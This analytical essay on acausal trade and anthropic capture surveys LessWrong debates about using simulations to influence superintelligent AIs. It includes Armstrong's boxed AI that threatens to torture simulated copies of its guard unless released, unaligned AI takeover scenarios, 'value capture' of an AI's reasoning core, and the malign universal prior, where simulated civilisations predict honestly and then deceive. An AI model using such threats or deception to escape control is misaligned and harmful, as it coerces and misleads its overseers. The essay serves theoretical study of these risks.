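In *Universes Out of Sync*, Heinen (2022) argues that acausal trade can't work, whether simulations are perfect or imperfect. The paper criticizes Scott Alexander's blog post "The Hour I First Believed" (2018). In that post, AIs that each control a universe simulate all the other universes, agree to adopt an average of everyone's values, and so merge into something like a god.

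Heinen argues that an AI can't trade acausally by running perfect simulations, because it would need to observe them. Heinen reasons that a perfect simulation is qualitatively identical to a real universe, and that real universes can't communicate with each other, so an AI can't communicate with a perfect simulation that it runs.

A simulation can be exactly like another universe without being cut off from the one it runs in. Bob's simulation of Alice's universe runs on a computer in his own, so he can inspect the computer's memory. If the simulation is accurate, he learns what Alice does without receiving anything from her, just as two people who multiply the same numbers on separate calculators get the same answer.

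Heinen adds that events in the simulation would influence the AI that runs it and push that AI's universe off its original path. That would be a problem if Bob's partners modelled him as someone who doesn't simulate anyone. If they include his simulations in the model, they face the regress of mutual prediction, which the ε program and Löb's theorem can end.

The argument against imperfect simulations is stronger. Small errors would grow until a universe and its simulation were out of sync, and nobody could detect this without seeing the other universe. A simple AI would also fall behind when it simulated a more complex one. To prevent that, the AIs would have to agree to limit their complexity, but they could only reach that agreement through acausal trade, so the proposal is circular.

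This is a serious problem for Alexander's story, in which every AI tracks every universe perfectly and in real time. Ordinary acausal trade needs much less. Bob has to predict whether Alice gives 2 units, and he can be wrong about the weather in her world as long as her choice doesn't depend on it. He can even sometimes be wrong about the choice. Suppose he gives his 3 units whenever he predicts that she will give, and his prediction is correct with probability a whatever she does. Alice then expects 8 + 3a units if she gives and 13 − 3a if she keeps, so giving is better for an evidential reasoner when a is above 5/6, or about 83%. Larger gains from trade would lower the accuracy required.

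Differences in timing matter even less, since separate universes have no common clock. Bob only has to make his prediction before he needs to act on it.

The difference in complexity is harder to overcome. Bob can't run a mind much larger than his computers can hold, and if Alice's choice depends on every detail of a long, irreducible process, he can't predict it with a simpler model. But he only needs to know her policy for this bargain, not the whole state of her world. If Alice is the more powerful of the two and wants the trade, she can adopt a policy simple enough for him to predict.

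## How running a copy of an agent can influence what it does

When Bob runs a copy of Alice to find out whether she will give, he also changes her reasons, because she now has to consider that she may be the copy. A simulator can exploit this by running agents that cannot tell they are in a simulation and rewarding those that act as it wishes. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* calls this anthropic capture. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson.

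Suppose Bob wants Alice to leave a forest in her world standing. He cannot reach that world, but he knows enough about it to run nine simulations of Alice at the moment she decides. Each simulated Alice sees exactly what the real one sees. If she spares the forest, Bob makes something in his own world that Alice values; otherwise he makes nothing. Alice can work out that somebody like Bob would do this, and if she gives equal weight to all ten instances of herself, she is 90% confident that she is one of his simulations.

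Her choice has the same form as the earlier bargain, in which she gained from giving 2 units for 3 if her credence that she was the copy was above 40%. In general, if the timber is worth c to her and Bob's reward is worth b, the threshold is c/(b + c). If the reward is worth ten times as much as the timber, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. The real Alice is in the same position as the copies and reaches the same conclusion, so the real forest survives even though Bob's actions have no causal effect on it.

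Bob has to spend resources on this even when it works perfectly, and its effect is in a world he will never see. Anthropic capture is therefore useful only to simulators who care what happens in such worlds, or who expect something in return.

### Rivals who simulate each other

quila (2023), a LessWrong user, describes two agents who capture each other. One wants to fill the universe with A and the other wants to fill it with B. Whichever comes into existence first can take everything. For both of them, half the universe is very good and all of it is only slightly better.

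Suppose two agents each value the whole universe at 1, half of it at 0.9, and none of it at 0. If each is equally likely to arrive first, each has an expected value of 0.5 if the first to arrive takes everything and 0.9 if the first always shares equally. Both would agree in advance to share, but neither exists yet, and the one that arrives first no longer needs the agreement.

Suppose the A-agent wakes up and finds itself alone. It has to consider that the B-agent may have come first and may be simulating it to see what it would do. In that case, if the A-agent refuses to share, the B-agent will shut down the simulation and fill the real universe with B. If the A-agent shares, the B-agent will share too. Let p be the A-agent's credence that it is in a simulation. Sharing is worth 0.9 in either case. Refusing is worth 1 if the A-agent is real and 0 if it is simulated, so its expected value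 is 1 − p. The A-agent should therefore share if p exceeds 0.1.

An agent with linear values, for whom half the universe is worth half as much as all of it, should share only if p exceeds 0.5. In general, if the whole universe is worth 1, the threshold is 1 minus the value of half the universe.

If each agent runs one simulation of the other, an agent that seems to have come first really has done so half the time, so p is 0.5. That is far above the threshold for agents with diminishing returns. Linear agents are exactly at their threshold and are indifferent, because they expect half the universe on average with or without the deal. The calculation also gives the right answer when the chances are unequal. An A-agent that was 95% likely to come first would put its chance of being simulated at 5% and correctly refuse, since a 95% chance of everything beats a guaranteed 0.9.

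Running ten simulations of an agent instead of one shouldn't change what it does if it cares how much A really exists, because all ten determine what happens to only one universe. If each agent runs ten and counts every instance equally, p rises to 10/11 and even linear agents share. But they gain nothing by sharing, since they still get half the universe on average.

According to quila, an agent that really is first has a reason to simulate a rival that doesn't exist. If the A-agent wouldn't run the simulation, the B-agent could predict this, and a B-agent that found itself alone would then know it was real and take everything. So each agent tests whether the other would both share and run the same test. This brings back the regress of mutual prediction, which the agents need some way to end, such as the small chance of stopping in Oesterheld's program.

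The result also depends on how much a simulated agent loses by refusing. If the real first agent would still leave a refuser something worth 0.5, the threshold doubles to 0.2. If it would leave something worth 0.9, there is no reason to share. The first agent must also know which rivals could have existed and understand their minds well enough to simulate them.

To pass the test, the agent has to bind itself while it is still uncertain whether it is real. Filling a universe takes a very long time, and a rival is unlikely to keep a detailed simulation running throughout. An agent that hadn't bound itself would gradually become sure that it was real and then take back the other half.

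quila extends the argument to many possible first arrivals and concludes that the first life form in our universe is probably computing us. The bargain itself extends easily. With n equally likely candidates, each one exchanges a 1/n chance of everything for a certain 1/n of everything, and any agent with diminishing returns prefers the certain share. Some agents need not even divide the universe, because matter can be "not suffering" and "not a staple" at the same time. But the conclusion about us needs more than this. The first life form wants to know what its rivals do once they control a universe, and humans are nowhere near controlling one. A commenter who liked the idea wasn't convinced by the conclusion either.

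### Threats and mergers

Scott Alexander's 2018 blog post, which Heinen criticises, describes a harsher use of copies called "simulation capture", based on a thought experiment by the researcher Stuart Armstrong. An AI locked in a box tells its guard that five minutes ago it started simulating a million conscious copies of the guard, that all of them are hearing this message, and that it will torture them unless the guard lets it out. If this is true, the guard is in the same position as Dr. Evil, but with only a one in 1,000,001 chance of being the original.

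Alexander also suggests that two copies of the same consciousness may be one consciousness running in two places, so simulating a person would move most of that person into the simulation. Capture doesn't depend on this idea.

The same post describes "values handshakes". Suppose one AI wants paperclips, another wants thumbtacks, and both know that the first would win a war between them 60% of the time. Instead of fighting, they can merge into a single successor that values paperclips and thumbtacks 60–40. This is better than dividing the territory, because the successor can use each material for whatever it suits best and has no border to defend. The AIs in Alexander's story merge this way. They can then influence mortals in universes they don't control by simulating those mortals, perhaps at the moment of death, and rewarding the ones who behaved well.

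The AI is threatening the guard, who would prefer that it had never simulated anyone. Bob is making Alice an offer, and she is glad that he rewards her copies. An agent known to give in to threats will attract more of them, so it may do better with a policy of ignoring them, even when it is probably a copy. It has no similar reason to turn down offers. quila's agents are also making each other an offer, since an agent that comes second would otherwise get nothing.

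### Could humanity capture an AI that has defeated it?

Matolcsi proposes that humanity itself should use anthropic capture. In some possible futures, people build a superintelligent AI that shares their aims, and their descendants control much of the universe. In others, an unaligned AI (one with aims people don't share) takes over the world and has no use for them. The descendants in the first kind of future would simulate many civilisations that are about to build an unaligned AI, in enough detail that an AI that had only just taken over couldn't tell it was in a simulation.

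A simulated AI passes the test if it prevents anyone from building dangerous rivals, leaves people free on Earth for at least a billion years, and changes its own code so that it can never go back on this. It then receives ten planets in the real universe. An AI that harms people, or that first tries to find out whether it is in a simulation, gets at most a server to run on.

By sparing the people on Earth, an AI that wants paperclips gives up one planet if it is real and gains ten if it is simulated. It should therefore spare them if it puts its chance of being simulated above 1/11. Once it has changed its code to spare them, it may conquer the rest of the universe. As it expands, it will become more confident that it is real, but the changed code will still prevent it from harming anyone on Earth.

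The bargain is easier with an AI that cares only about its own survival, because it gives up almost nothing it values by leaving Earth alone. Matolcsi would give such an AI, if simulated, a 50% chance of survival if it spared people and at most a 25% chance if it refused. It would be certain to survive if it handed power to a successor that served humanity and protected the original AI. With these odds, even a small chance of being simulated would make sparing people worthwhile.

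An expanding AI may lose more than one planet by sparing Earth, since it might want to turn Earth into a factory and starting elsewhere would delay it. Using figures from the philosopher Toby Ord, Matolcsi estimates that the AI would lose at most a hundred-millionth of the reachable universe from a year's delay. The simulators could offer more than that, and Matolcsi thinks enough people would support setting aside a ten-millionth of humanity's resources for such offers.

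It is less clear that anyone would hand over the planets once the danger had passed. This is a bad deal for total welfare, because the descendants would give up ten planets to save one elsewhere. Wei Dai, who helped develop updateless decision theory, compares a commitment made today to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, which an adult would ignore. Another commenter replies that the AI wouldn't know whether people would keep the promise either, so it would put the chance at about half and still take the deal. At those odds, its expected reward would fall from ten planets to five and its threshold would rise from 1/11 to 1/6, which many simulations could still exceed.

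### Payment matters more than the number of copies

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had already argued that decision theory would not make an unaligned AI generous. In the discussion of Matolcsi's post, he objects that the simulations add nothing to the argument, because an AI that wants paperclips in the real world cares how many paperclips its policy produces there, not how many copies of it see a simulated Earth.

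Let w be the share of relevant worlds in which humanity wins, and R the number of planets that each winning civilisation gives to AIs that spare people. A policy of sparing people then gains wR planets and loses 1 − w. If w is 20%, R has to exceed four for the policy to gain more than it loses. Giving ten planets to each of a million copies has the same effect as giving ten million planets to one copy.

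Matolcsi accepts this for an AI that maximises expected paperclips, but would still run many simulations because the first AI to take over might reason less carefully and be swayed by the number of copies. Soares thinks it is no easier to get an AI with this exact flaw than to get a friendly one. His logic is right, but the extra simulations would use few resources compared with the planets, so they seem a reasonable precaution against an AI that counts copies.

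The more important disagreement is about w. Soares points out that being 20% confident of success isn't the same as expecting success in 20% of worlds. On the many-worlds reading of quantum physics, chance events split reality into branches. Controlling AI may be easy enough that nearly every branch succeeds, or hard enough that nearly every branch fails. If success would take 75 lucky coin tosses, only about one branch in 4 × 10²² survives. Even if the survivors traded away everything they owned, they could hardly buy a single star for the branches that failed.

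Matolcsi replies that the survivors need not have split off from us recently and could come from any civilisation enough like ours to think of the same proposal. According to Soares, branches that split off very late care most about us, but nearly all of them are doomed. He thinks more of the branches that split off earlier survive, but they have many more lost populations to rescue.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt then argues that chance has a larger effect than Soares allows. Suppose one researcher's whole career reduces the risk of takeover by only one in ten billion. A chance event at conception could have prevented that researcher from being born, so it could shift the odds by the same amount. Even a week's illness could shift them by about one in ten trillion. Both figures are far larger than one in 4 × 10²².

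Soares accepts that random events can change who is born, so worlds that branched off decades ago have much better odds. Soares's best guess is still that saving the doomed worlds now would take more than 75 lucky coin tosses. Greenblatt's argument makes such extreme odds hard to believe for anyone who also thinks safety research is worth doing, but it doesn't make the bargain workable. If one world in a billion survives, each survivor has to give up about a billion planets for every planet saved.

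### Guessing which minds to simulate

Soares also argued that the survivors wouldn't know whom to compensate. One unaligned AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. The survivors can imagine a huge number of doomed civilisations, but most of those never existed, so nearly all the resources they gave away would be wasted.

Soares compares this to a gas that was once squeezed into the corner of a box and has long since spread out. A plausible arrangement of its molecules is easy to describe, but an arrangement that would return to the corner if time ran backwards is much harder. Similarly, the survivors can easily invent a plausible civilisation but can't easily tell which ones physics produced. If they had 50 bits of uncertainty about this, only about one simulation in 10¹⁵ would match a real AI. Soares concludes that a real AI could therefore ignore them.

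But the AI has the same difficulty. Suppose there are a million plausible kinds of AI, and only 1,000 of them take over a real world, each of them once. The survivors can't tell which 1,000, so they simulate 10,000 kinds chosen at random from the million, and only about ten of the simulations match a real AI.

An AI in one of these 11,000 situations knows its own kind but doesn't know whether that kind is among the 1,000, so it can't use its kind to infer whether it is simulated. Its chance of being in a simulation is 10,000 in 11,000, or 10/11, and it should spare people. An AI that somehow knew its kind was among the 1,000 would expect only 0.01 simulations of its kind for every real instance. It would put its chance of being simulated at about 1% and refuse to spare people.

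So the objection works only if the AI knows better than the simulators which minds really arise. Matolcsi argues that civilisations with galaxies of computers could sample the possible AIs fairly accurately by simulating how people create them. A young AI on a single planet is unlikely to know more about this than they do.

Matolcsi offered Soares a bet on the question, to be decided by judges. While they worked out the terms, Soares conceded that the argument was "straightforwardly incorrect". AIs should accept the trade even if the simulators guess poorly, provided the AIs can't predict any difference between the values of simulated and real AIs. The simulators might not have to guess at all, because they could wait for a real alien species in their region to launch an unaligned AI and test that one.

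One commenter thought that an ideal reasoner would notice if physics would never produce its world. Soares agrees that it could be very hard to fool a real superintelligence about this. That is a good reason to doubt the scheme would work on a mature AI, and it explains why Matolcsi wants the AI to bind itself before it becomes much smarter.

Soares also thinks the simulators don't need to hide if they and the AI can meet. Instead of secretly giving the AI two stars for leaving one to its makers, aliens could openly buy stored copies of the makers for one star and give the makers the other. But aliens might buy us for their own reasons, so Soares expects a strange future more than a pleasant one. Matolcsi would still run simulations, because they also give AIs a reason to be merciful when no friendly aliens are within reach.

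### Simulators who want something else

An unaligned AI could use the same method against humanity. Lucius Bushnaq, commenting on Matolcsi's post, suggests that an AI that has won could simulate its early period to convince its younger self that it can safely ignore people. Since it wins more often than humanity does, it would need fewer simulations.

Suppose humanity wins in one world out of 100 and runs 1,000 simulations there, while one real AI takes over in each of the other 99 worlds. An AI that seems to have just taken over is then about 91% likely to be in a human simulation. If each of the 99 AIs later runs a little over 100 simulations of its younger self, that probability falls below 1/11 (about 9%), and the younger AI seems to have no reason to spare anyone.

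But the 1/11 threshold assumes that an AI outside the human simulations is real and has a planet to lose. If nothing depends on what the AI does in the added simulations, it can leave them out of its calculation and still compare 1,000 cases in which mercy gains it ten planets with 99 in which mercy loses it one. To change its younger self's mind, the AI has to reward copies that refuse. Matolcsi similarly replies that outbidding humanity would take more resources than running the simulations.

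An AI that wants paperclips would find it hard to offer such a reward. It would already make as many paperclips as it can, so it could only favour refusal by promising to make fewer if a copy showed mercy. An AI that wants to survive could reward its copies by letting them live, which would take few resources. Matolcsi admits not knowing how to reason about that case.

Bushnaq doubts this arms race would happen. In ordinary bargaining, a side that would probably lose a fight still gets a small share, roughly in proportion to its chance of winning. Bushnaq doesn't see why simulations would change that. Greenblatt replies that a small share may be enough, since a hundred-millionth of the expected resources should stop the AI from killing everyone.

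The comparison with Pascal's wager also applies here, since other simulators might want countless different things. Soares asks why a simulator would reward an AI for being kind to its makers rather than for making corkscrews or pursuing its own goals well. If the AI can't tell what its simulators want, it might as well pursue its own goals.

The same arithmetic shows the limits of this objection. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 4% chance that it is real, a 1% chance that it is in a simulation whose operators would give it ten planets for sparing people, and a 95% chance that its simulators want something unrelated. Sparing people then gains it 0.1 planets on average and loses it 0.04, so it should still spare them. The simulators with unrelated demands do not affect this choice, however many there are. But if there were also a 1% chance that its simulators would give it ten planets for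 killing everyone, the two rewards would cancel and the AI would not spare people.

Most other demands are also compatible with sparing people. Someone who wants staples can have them made from any planet, so Earth can be left alone. The objection is therefore strong only if simulators who want people dead, or who want Earth in particular, offer about as much as those who want people alive. Matolcsi thinks humanity's descendants have an unusually clear reason to simulate this moment in history, which seems plausible.

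In what quila calls "value capture", a distant AI tries to take over the aims of an AI on Earth. The Earth AI has a fixed description of what it should value and a separate reasoning core that searches for the best plan. The distant AI runs many copies of this core with its own values attached, and misleads them into believing that they have the Earth AI's values. A core that knows about this can't tell which AI's values it really serves. Since most copies serve the distant AI, the core looks for a plan that suits the distant AI. The attack fails against a core that accepts whatever values it appears to have.

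A commenter objected that there could be 10^(10^30) other AIs capable of running such copies. quila replied that the population might be easier to estimate than its size suggests. Civilisations may tend to make the same mistakes and so produce clusters of AIs with similar values. The simulators might also all tell their copies to gather computing power, estimate who is running such simulations, and serve a mixture of the simulators' values. If that worked, the Earth AI would serve many simulators at once, and each simulator's influence would depend on how many of the copies it ran.

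## When a simulator owns an observer-rich state and when it shares control

A simulator that has to share its influence over an agent might prefer states that nobody else can run, as the LessWrong comment on sim-blockers suggests.

### The comment

The comment replies to Clément L, a physics student whose post *Computational irreducibility challenges the simulation hypothesis* argues that irreducibility is a sim blocker in Chalmers's sense. Most processes have no shortcut for predicting them, unlike gliders in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Gliders are small patterns that move so regularly that their positions can be predicted without computing every cell. Without such a shortcut, a computer inside our universe couldn't work out the universe's future before it arrived. Simulations would then be poor tools for prediction, fewer civilisations would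 run them, and we would be less likely to be sims.

A commenter answered that anthropic capture depends on whether anyone, in any world, can run a copy of our experiences that we couldn't tell from the original, not on how fast they run it. Suppose a simulator in a world cut off from ours needs ten lifetimes of our universe to run one copy of it. The people in the copy wouldn't notice the delay, because their clocks and thoughts would slow down together. They would be further instances of us, and their existence would change what we should expect. The same would hold if the simulator started only after our universe had ended. In the commenter's view, every occurrence of an observer adds to the same total, whatever its date, unless the simulator adds something that reveals the date.

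This seems right for anyone who thinks that copies count, since an observer can't take account of a date she can't see. It also means that irreducibility would protect observers from capture only if it made simulations take too much computing power to run, not if it merely made them slow.

One commenter wasn't sure that capturing an observer-rich state takes a lot of computation. A program for the Game of Life can store what happens to large blocks of cells and reuse the results. If the smallest parts of our universe can be combined in a similar way, a simulator could assemble a large state from small ones it had already solved, and capture would take little computation. The simulator would also have to know which universe to run, perhaps by ruling out every starting configuration that leads to something we don't observe.

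Clément L didn't see why anyone would need to identify our starting configuration. The commenter explained that a simulator needs it to find our universe and run it in full detail, and then added an argument that they had left out before. (The reply uses the abbreviation "AC" without explaining it. It probably stands for anthropic capture, since the commenter goes on to discuss whether capture would be cheap.)

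According to this argument, a certain sort of simulator might "fully own" whatever it controls alone, which suggests that such states are worth more to it and gives it a reason to make them hard for others to run. Irreducibility could keep out every simulator after the first, provided that a simulator can apply it to the states it wants to protect. The commenter's example, a cryptographic sim-blocker, makes a small state depend on something much larger, so that nobody can reproduce the small state without computing the large one too. Observers might then typically find themselves in places that somebody has made hard to capture. The commenter adds that this bears on acausal trade among agents who can use such blockers and agents who can't.

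The commenter doesn't say what control consists of, how simulators share it or how much sole control is worth.

### Hardware, events and choices

Bob and Carol live in worlds that can't affect each other, and each runs an identical simulation of Alice and her surroundings. Bob has complete control of his own computer, so he can slow it down, make backups or switch it off, and Carol can't stop him.

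Bob also has complete control of what happens next in his copy. If he makes it snow, his Alice sees snow but Carol's does not. The two simulators are then running different states, and Carol has no control over Bob's.

Until the snow falls, though, the two Alices see and think the same things. If one decides to open a letter, so does the other, because the same program with the same input gives the same result. Neither simulator can change the decision without first changing their own run, which makes the copies differ. So Bob and Carol share control of what Alice chooses, though not of their computers or of what happens to her afterwards.

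A simulator fully owns a state, as I use the term here, when no other simulator's plans affect what the observers in it have reason to choose. Bob doesn't fully own Alice's state if he will reward her for opening the letter and Carol, who also simulates her, will punish her for it. Alice can't tell whose computer she is on, so she has to weigh both possibilities. The Alice in Bob's simulation may leave the letter closed for fear of a punishment that Bob would never carry out.

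Bob can't gain full ownership just by making his Alice unique. Suppose he writes a random 50-digit number on her wall. Carol will almost certainly never run an Alice who sees that number, but she can show her own Alices random numbers too. An Alice who sees 50 digits can't tell whether Bob or Carol chose them, so she must consider both. Bob is the only one who runs this exact state, but he still shares control of Alice's policy. The number would help him only if Alice could recognise it as his.

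### Dividing control by measure

A simple way to say how much of the shared choice each simulator controls is to divide it by measure:

control share = own weight / total weight.

If Bob's copies of Alice have a weight of 1, Carol's have a weight of 3 and those of a third simulator, Dan, have a weight of 6, the simulators' shares of control are 10%, 30% and 60%. The total weight should include any instance of Alice that nobody simulates. If the original Alice also exists, with a weight of 2, the total is 12, the simulators' shares drop to about 8%, 25% and 50%, and the remaining 17% belongs to no simulator.

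A simulator with a larger share doesn't always have more influence over Alice's choice, because she also considers what each simulator would do for her. Suppose we leave the original out again, and she has to choose between a red door and a blue one. Dan will give her 1 unit of something she wants if she picks blue, Carol will give her 4 if she picks red, and Bob will give her 10 if she picks blue. Red is worth 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 to her and blue is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.6, so she picks blue. Although Bob has only a tenth of the weight, she would pick red without him, because Dan's share would then be two thirds and Carol's one third, making blue worth 0.67 and red 1.33.

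This calculation is appropriate if Alice cares about what happens to the instance she turns out to be. If she cares only about how much of something exists in the real world, she would ignore the weights and compare the total amounts the simulators would provide, as Nate Soares argued about the paperclip-maximizing AI.

A simulator can gain influence over the first kind of Alice by adding weight. Bob would need to raise his weight from 1 to 9 to control half of her choice. But if Carol and Dan also multiply their weights by nine, the shares return to 10%, 30% and 60%, and all three have spent resources without gaining influence.

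### What rivals would spend

The economist Gordon Tullock studied rent-seeking, in which people spend resources to get a larger share of existing wealth instead of creating new wealth. The standard model of this is the Tullock contest. Tullock had human politics in mind, so applying the model to simulators is only an illustration, but it gives an idea of how much they might waste.

Suppose n rivals compete for a prize worth V, here the influence over Alice's choice, and each gets a part of it equal to its part of the total spending. A rival that spends x while the others together spend Y ends up with

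V × x / (x + Y) − x.

One more unit of spending brings in V × Y / (x + Y)², so the rival stops spending more when this return falls to 1. If all the rivals are alike, Y is (n − 1)x. Each then spends V(n − 1)/n², which leaves it V/n² of its share of the prize. For a prize worth 100, the results are as follows.

| Rivals | Each spends | Each keeps | All spend together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 25 | 25 | 50 |
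| **3** | 22.2 | 11.1 | 66.7 |
| **10** | 9 | 1 | 90 |

A sole owner would need to spend almost nothing and would keep nearly all of the 100. Sole control is therefore worth up to 75 more than sharing with one rival, and up to 99 more than sharing with nine. Removing only some rivals is worth much less. If one of ten simulators drops out, each of the remaining nine keeps 1.23 instead of 1.

Simulators in separate worlds can't see one another's spending or count their rivals, which might reduce waste. If two simulators each wrongly believe that ten are competing, each spends 9, gets half the prize (50), and keeps 41. The model also assumes that influence grows smoothly with weight, but Alice's choice between the doors flips at a threshold. A simulator far from that threshold gains nothing by adding a few copies.

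### What gives a copy its weight

Two people who disagree about measure will disagree about who controls Alice. In the table below, Bob runs one copy of her, Carol runs three and Dan runs six. A computer program needs 10 fewer bits to point to Bob's copy than to any of the others.

| Theory of measure | Shares of Bob, Carol and Dan | How to gain a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| **Count every run** | 10%, 30%, 60% | Run more copies |
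| **Weight by description length** | 99.1%, 0.3%, 0.6% | Make a copy easier to point to |
| **Count identical experiences once** | A third each, if all three then treat her differently | Give her more distinct futures |

The commenter's idea of adding up every occurrence best fits the first theory, under which computing power directly gives a simulator control, as the contest assumes. But it can be unclear what counts as one run. If Bob's computer does every calculation twice to catch errors, counting this as two Alices would double his weight without changing anything she could notice.

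Weighting by description length comes from the Solomonoff prior, or universal prior, an idealised way to assign probabilities to data. As Mark Xu explains in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, the prior includes every program that would print the data and gives shorter programs more weight. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a program that is 10 bits shorter gets 1,024 times the weight.

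Some people weigh observers in the same way. A program that picks out Alice's experiences has to specify a universe and her location in it. If a thousand copies of her are scattered through a universe, the program can specify any of a thousand locations. A single copy counts for about as much if it is next to a landmark that makes its location 10 bits shorter to describe. A reviewer of Xu's post makes this point with a story about a godlike being that wakes up in a magic circle and wonders why it is itself and not a milkmaid. It concludes that it is probably in a simulation, because simulators would have reason to encode its point of view in the simplest parts of their universe that they could control.

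### Competing to be simple

The researcher Paul Christiano analysed in 2016 how civilisations might compete for this kind of weight. Suppose people use the universal prior to predict what a camera will record, and base important economic decisions on the predictions. One program that predicts the recording simulates our physics and then specifies the camera's location, which takes many bits. Another simulates a universe with simpler laws, where a civilisation arises, studies ours and writes out what our camera will record. The second program may be shorter, and the prior gives shorter programs more weight however long they take to run. The civilisation could predict correctly for a long time, gaining weight whenever other programs made mistakes, and then make a false prediction when a decision mattered to it.

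The person using the prior is in a similar position to Alice. Their expectations are a mixture of different programs' predictions, and each civilisation's share of control is its fraction of that mixture.

Xu estimates that specifying a Game of Life world that produces intelligent life, along with a way to read data from it, might take only about 16 bytes, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000. Xu thinks it would take at least a million bytes to describe the situation of someone using the prior to make an important decision. A civilisation can also ignore users whose decisions don't interest it. If it cares about only one user in a million, it can put a million times as much weight on the data those users see, which is like saving 20 bits.

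*Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* objects that the civilisation wouldn't know how to send its predictions. The program writes its output on a tape that nobody inside can see, and the rules for writing are independent of the rules that govern the inhabitants' world. In one example, 80 instructions could each write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. That gives 3⁸⁰ possibilities, or about 10³⁸, and nothing the inhabitants observe favours any of them. The inhabitants would also risk their existence by making a false prediction, since the user might then stop running the program.

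Christiano replied that the camera has the same problem. It is an arbitrary object on one planet, so a program needs many extra instructions to read data from it. A civilisation that wanted a program to read its data could put the data somewhere easier to specify, such as in the highest-energy events in its universe, and could use many such places at once. This is a good answer, because weight is relative. The civilisation only needs its signals to be easier to find than a camera that nobody designed for the purpose, so it doesn't need to know where the program reads from. But the reply doesn't show that many civilisations would want to try.

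No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that beings inside a program therefore can't, strictly speaking, use it or simulate anyone else who does. They could still compete to influence people who use approximations. Each civilisation's weight would then depend on the approximation, so it might not halve with each extra bit.

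If it does hold, one simulator may nearly own a state without blocking anybody. Suppose a unit of computing gives Bob 1,000 times as much weight as it gives Carol. In the contest over a prize of 100, each then spends only about 0.1, and Bob gets 99.9% of the control, or 99.8 after subtracting what he spent. Carol would gain nothing by spending more. Xu similarly suggests that one simple universe might have most of the influence over any given decision, partly because few other simple universes would contain anyone interested in it.

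However, which universe is simplest depends on the programming language used to describe it. A universe that takes 100 bits to describe in one language may take 120 in another, which reduces its weight by a factor of about a million. Description lengths in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be large. So "Bob controls 99% of Alice's choice" has no definite meaning until we specify which language determines the weights, and it is hard to see what would make one language the right one.

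A variant called the speed prior also penalises programs for running longer, giving a program that needs ten times as many steps about a tenth of the weight. The commenter's claim that a slow simulation counts as much as a fast one therefore doesn't hold under every theory of measure.

### Rivals of equal weight

The contest is most wasteful when the rivals are evenly matched. In the discussion of *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that civilisations competing for weight would bargain early to avoid wasting resources. They would then spend only enough to keep their combined weight above that of programs that contain no civilisations.

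Rivals could save a lot by agreeing to spend less. If ten equal rivals compete for a prize worth 100 and agree to spend only 0.1 each, each gets a tenth of the prize and keeps 9.9 after spending, compared with 1 without the agreement. But a rival that secretly spent 8.6 would get about 90% of the prize and keep about 82, and nobody could catch it if the rivals were in separate worlds. The agreement is therefore itself an acausal trade and, like any other, needs support such as correlated reasoning or accurate prediction.

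Xu describes another arrangement for 100 equally influential universes that want different things. Each has only a 1% chance of trying to exert influence, so each gets about a hundredth of the resources on average. Xu thinks they would stick to this for the reasons behind functional decision theory. Under that theory, which is related to updateless decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of every copy of its reasoning.

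This arrangement wastes less than a fight, but without a shared source of randomness, the universes can't ensure that exactly one of them acts. There is a 37% chance that none does and a 26% chance that two or more do. Even if those that clash split the prize without further loss, each universe's expected share is about 0.63% instead of 1%. That is still 63 times the 0.01% that each would keep in a contest among 100.

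The user of the prior could also make it harder to compete. Xu suggests letting very precise historical data determine which version of the prior to use. A distant civilisation would then have to simulate that history in detail to find out whether the chosen version favoured it. Xu notes that this may not stop civilisations that can simulate history easily, or ones that coordinate acausally. The commenter's sim-blocker uses the same idea by making a small state depend on a large one.

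### Counting identical experiences once

According to the third theory, Alice has one experience no matter how many computers produce it. As long as the copies are identical, Dan gains nothing by running six of them, and Bob has no reason to mind. *Algorithmic idealism*, which also rejects counting copies, leads to a similar result.

Control still has to be divided once the simulators treat Alice differently. If Bob gives her sunshine, Carol gives her rain and Dan gives her snow, she has three possible futures, and each simulator has a third of the weight. If Carol and Dan give her exactly the same snow, she has two possible futures, and Bob has half the weight.

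Simulators could still compete for weight by running slightly different versions of the same agent. For example, Bob could run 100 Alices, each with a slightly different pattern of clouds. He would then be responsible for 100 of her 102 distinct futures and have 98% of the weight. To prevent this, the theory would have to specify how different two experiences must be to count separately, or give less weight to futures that differ only in small details.

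So a simulator can increase its share under any of these theories, but the best way to do it depends on the theory. Stopping Carol from making identical copies protects Bob's share if every run counts. It does little if Bob's copy is already much easier to point to, and nothing by itself if identical experiences count once.

### Which simulator is first?

The commenter proposes to keep out simulators "after the first". This makes sense if Bob and Carol live in the same galaxy and Bob builds his computers a million years before Carol builds hers. quila's rivals also compete to be first in a single universe. But simulators in separate universes have no common clock, so none comes before the others. Being first also doesn't give a simulator a larger share if, as the commenter said earlier, a copy adds just as much weight when someone runs it after our universe has ended.

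"First" might instead mean the simulator from whom the others got the idea. Suppose Carol learns about Bob's state by simulating Bob. He could protect the state by making himself hard to simulate. But Carol might also find it by running every program up to a certain length. Then she wouldn't have got the idea from Bob, and his precautions wouldn't affect her. Bob and Carol could each correctly regard the other as the latecomer.

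Under description-length weighting, the first simulator could have the greatest weight. Xu considers whether this lead might grow, since civilisations that gained control of other universes could use them to influence the prior further, until the simplest civilisation had most of the influence. Xu isn't sure whether this effect would be strong or negligible, because each universe they took over would be more complex and so would add little weight. Having the greatest weight also wouldn't prevent other simulators from sharing control.

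It is better to drop the word "owns." To give Bob sole control, a blocker has to stop everyone else who would otherwise run Alice, including simulators who have never heard of Bob and may already have run her.

### Who loses by sharing?

Many simulators would have little reason to want sole control. If Bob runs Alice's town because he wants the people in it to be happy, Carol's copies don't stop him from doing that. Her threats might lead his Alice to make some bad choices, but he can make up for them later in his own run.

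Bob also loses little if he only wants to predict what the real Alice will do. Carol's copies may change Alice's choice, but they change the choice of Bob's copy in the same way, so his prediction is still correct.

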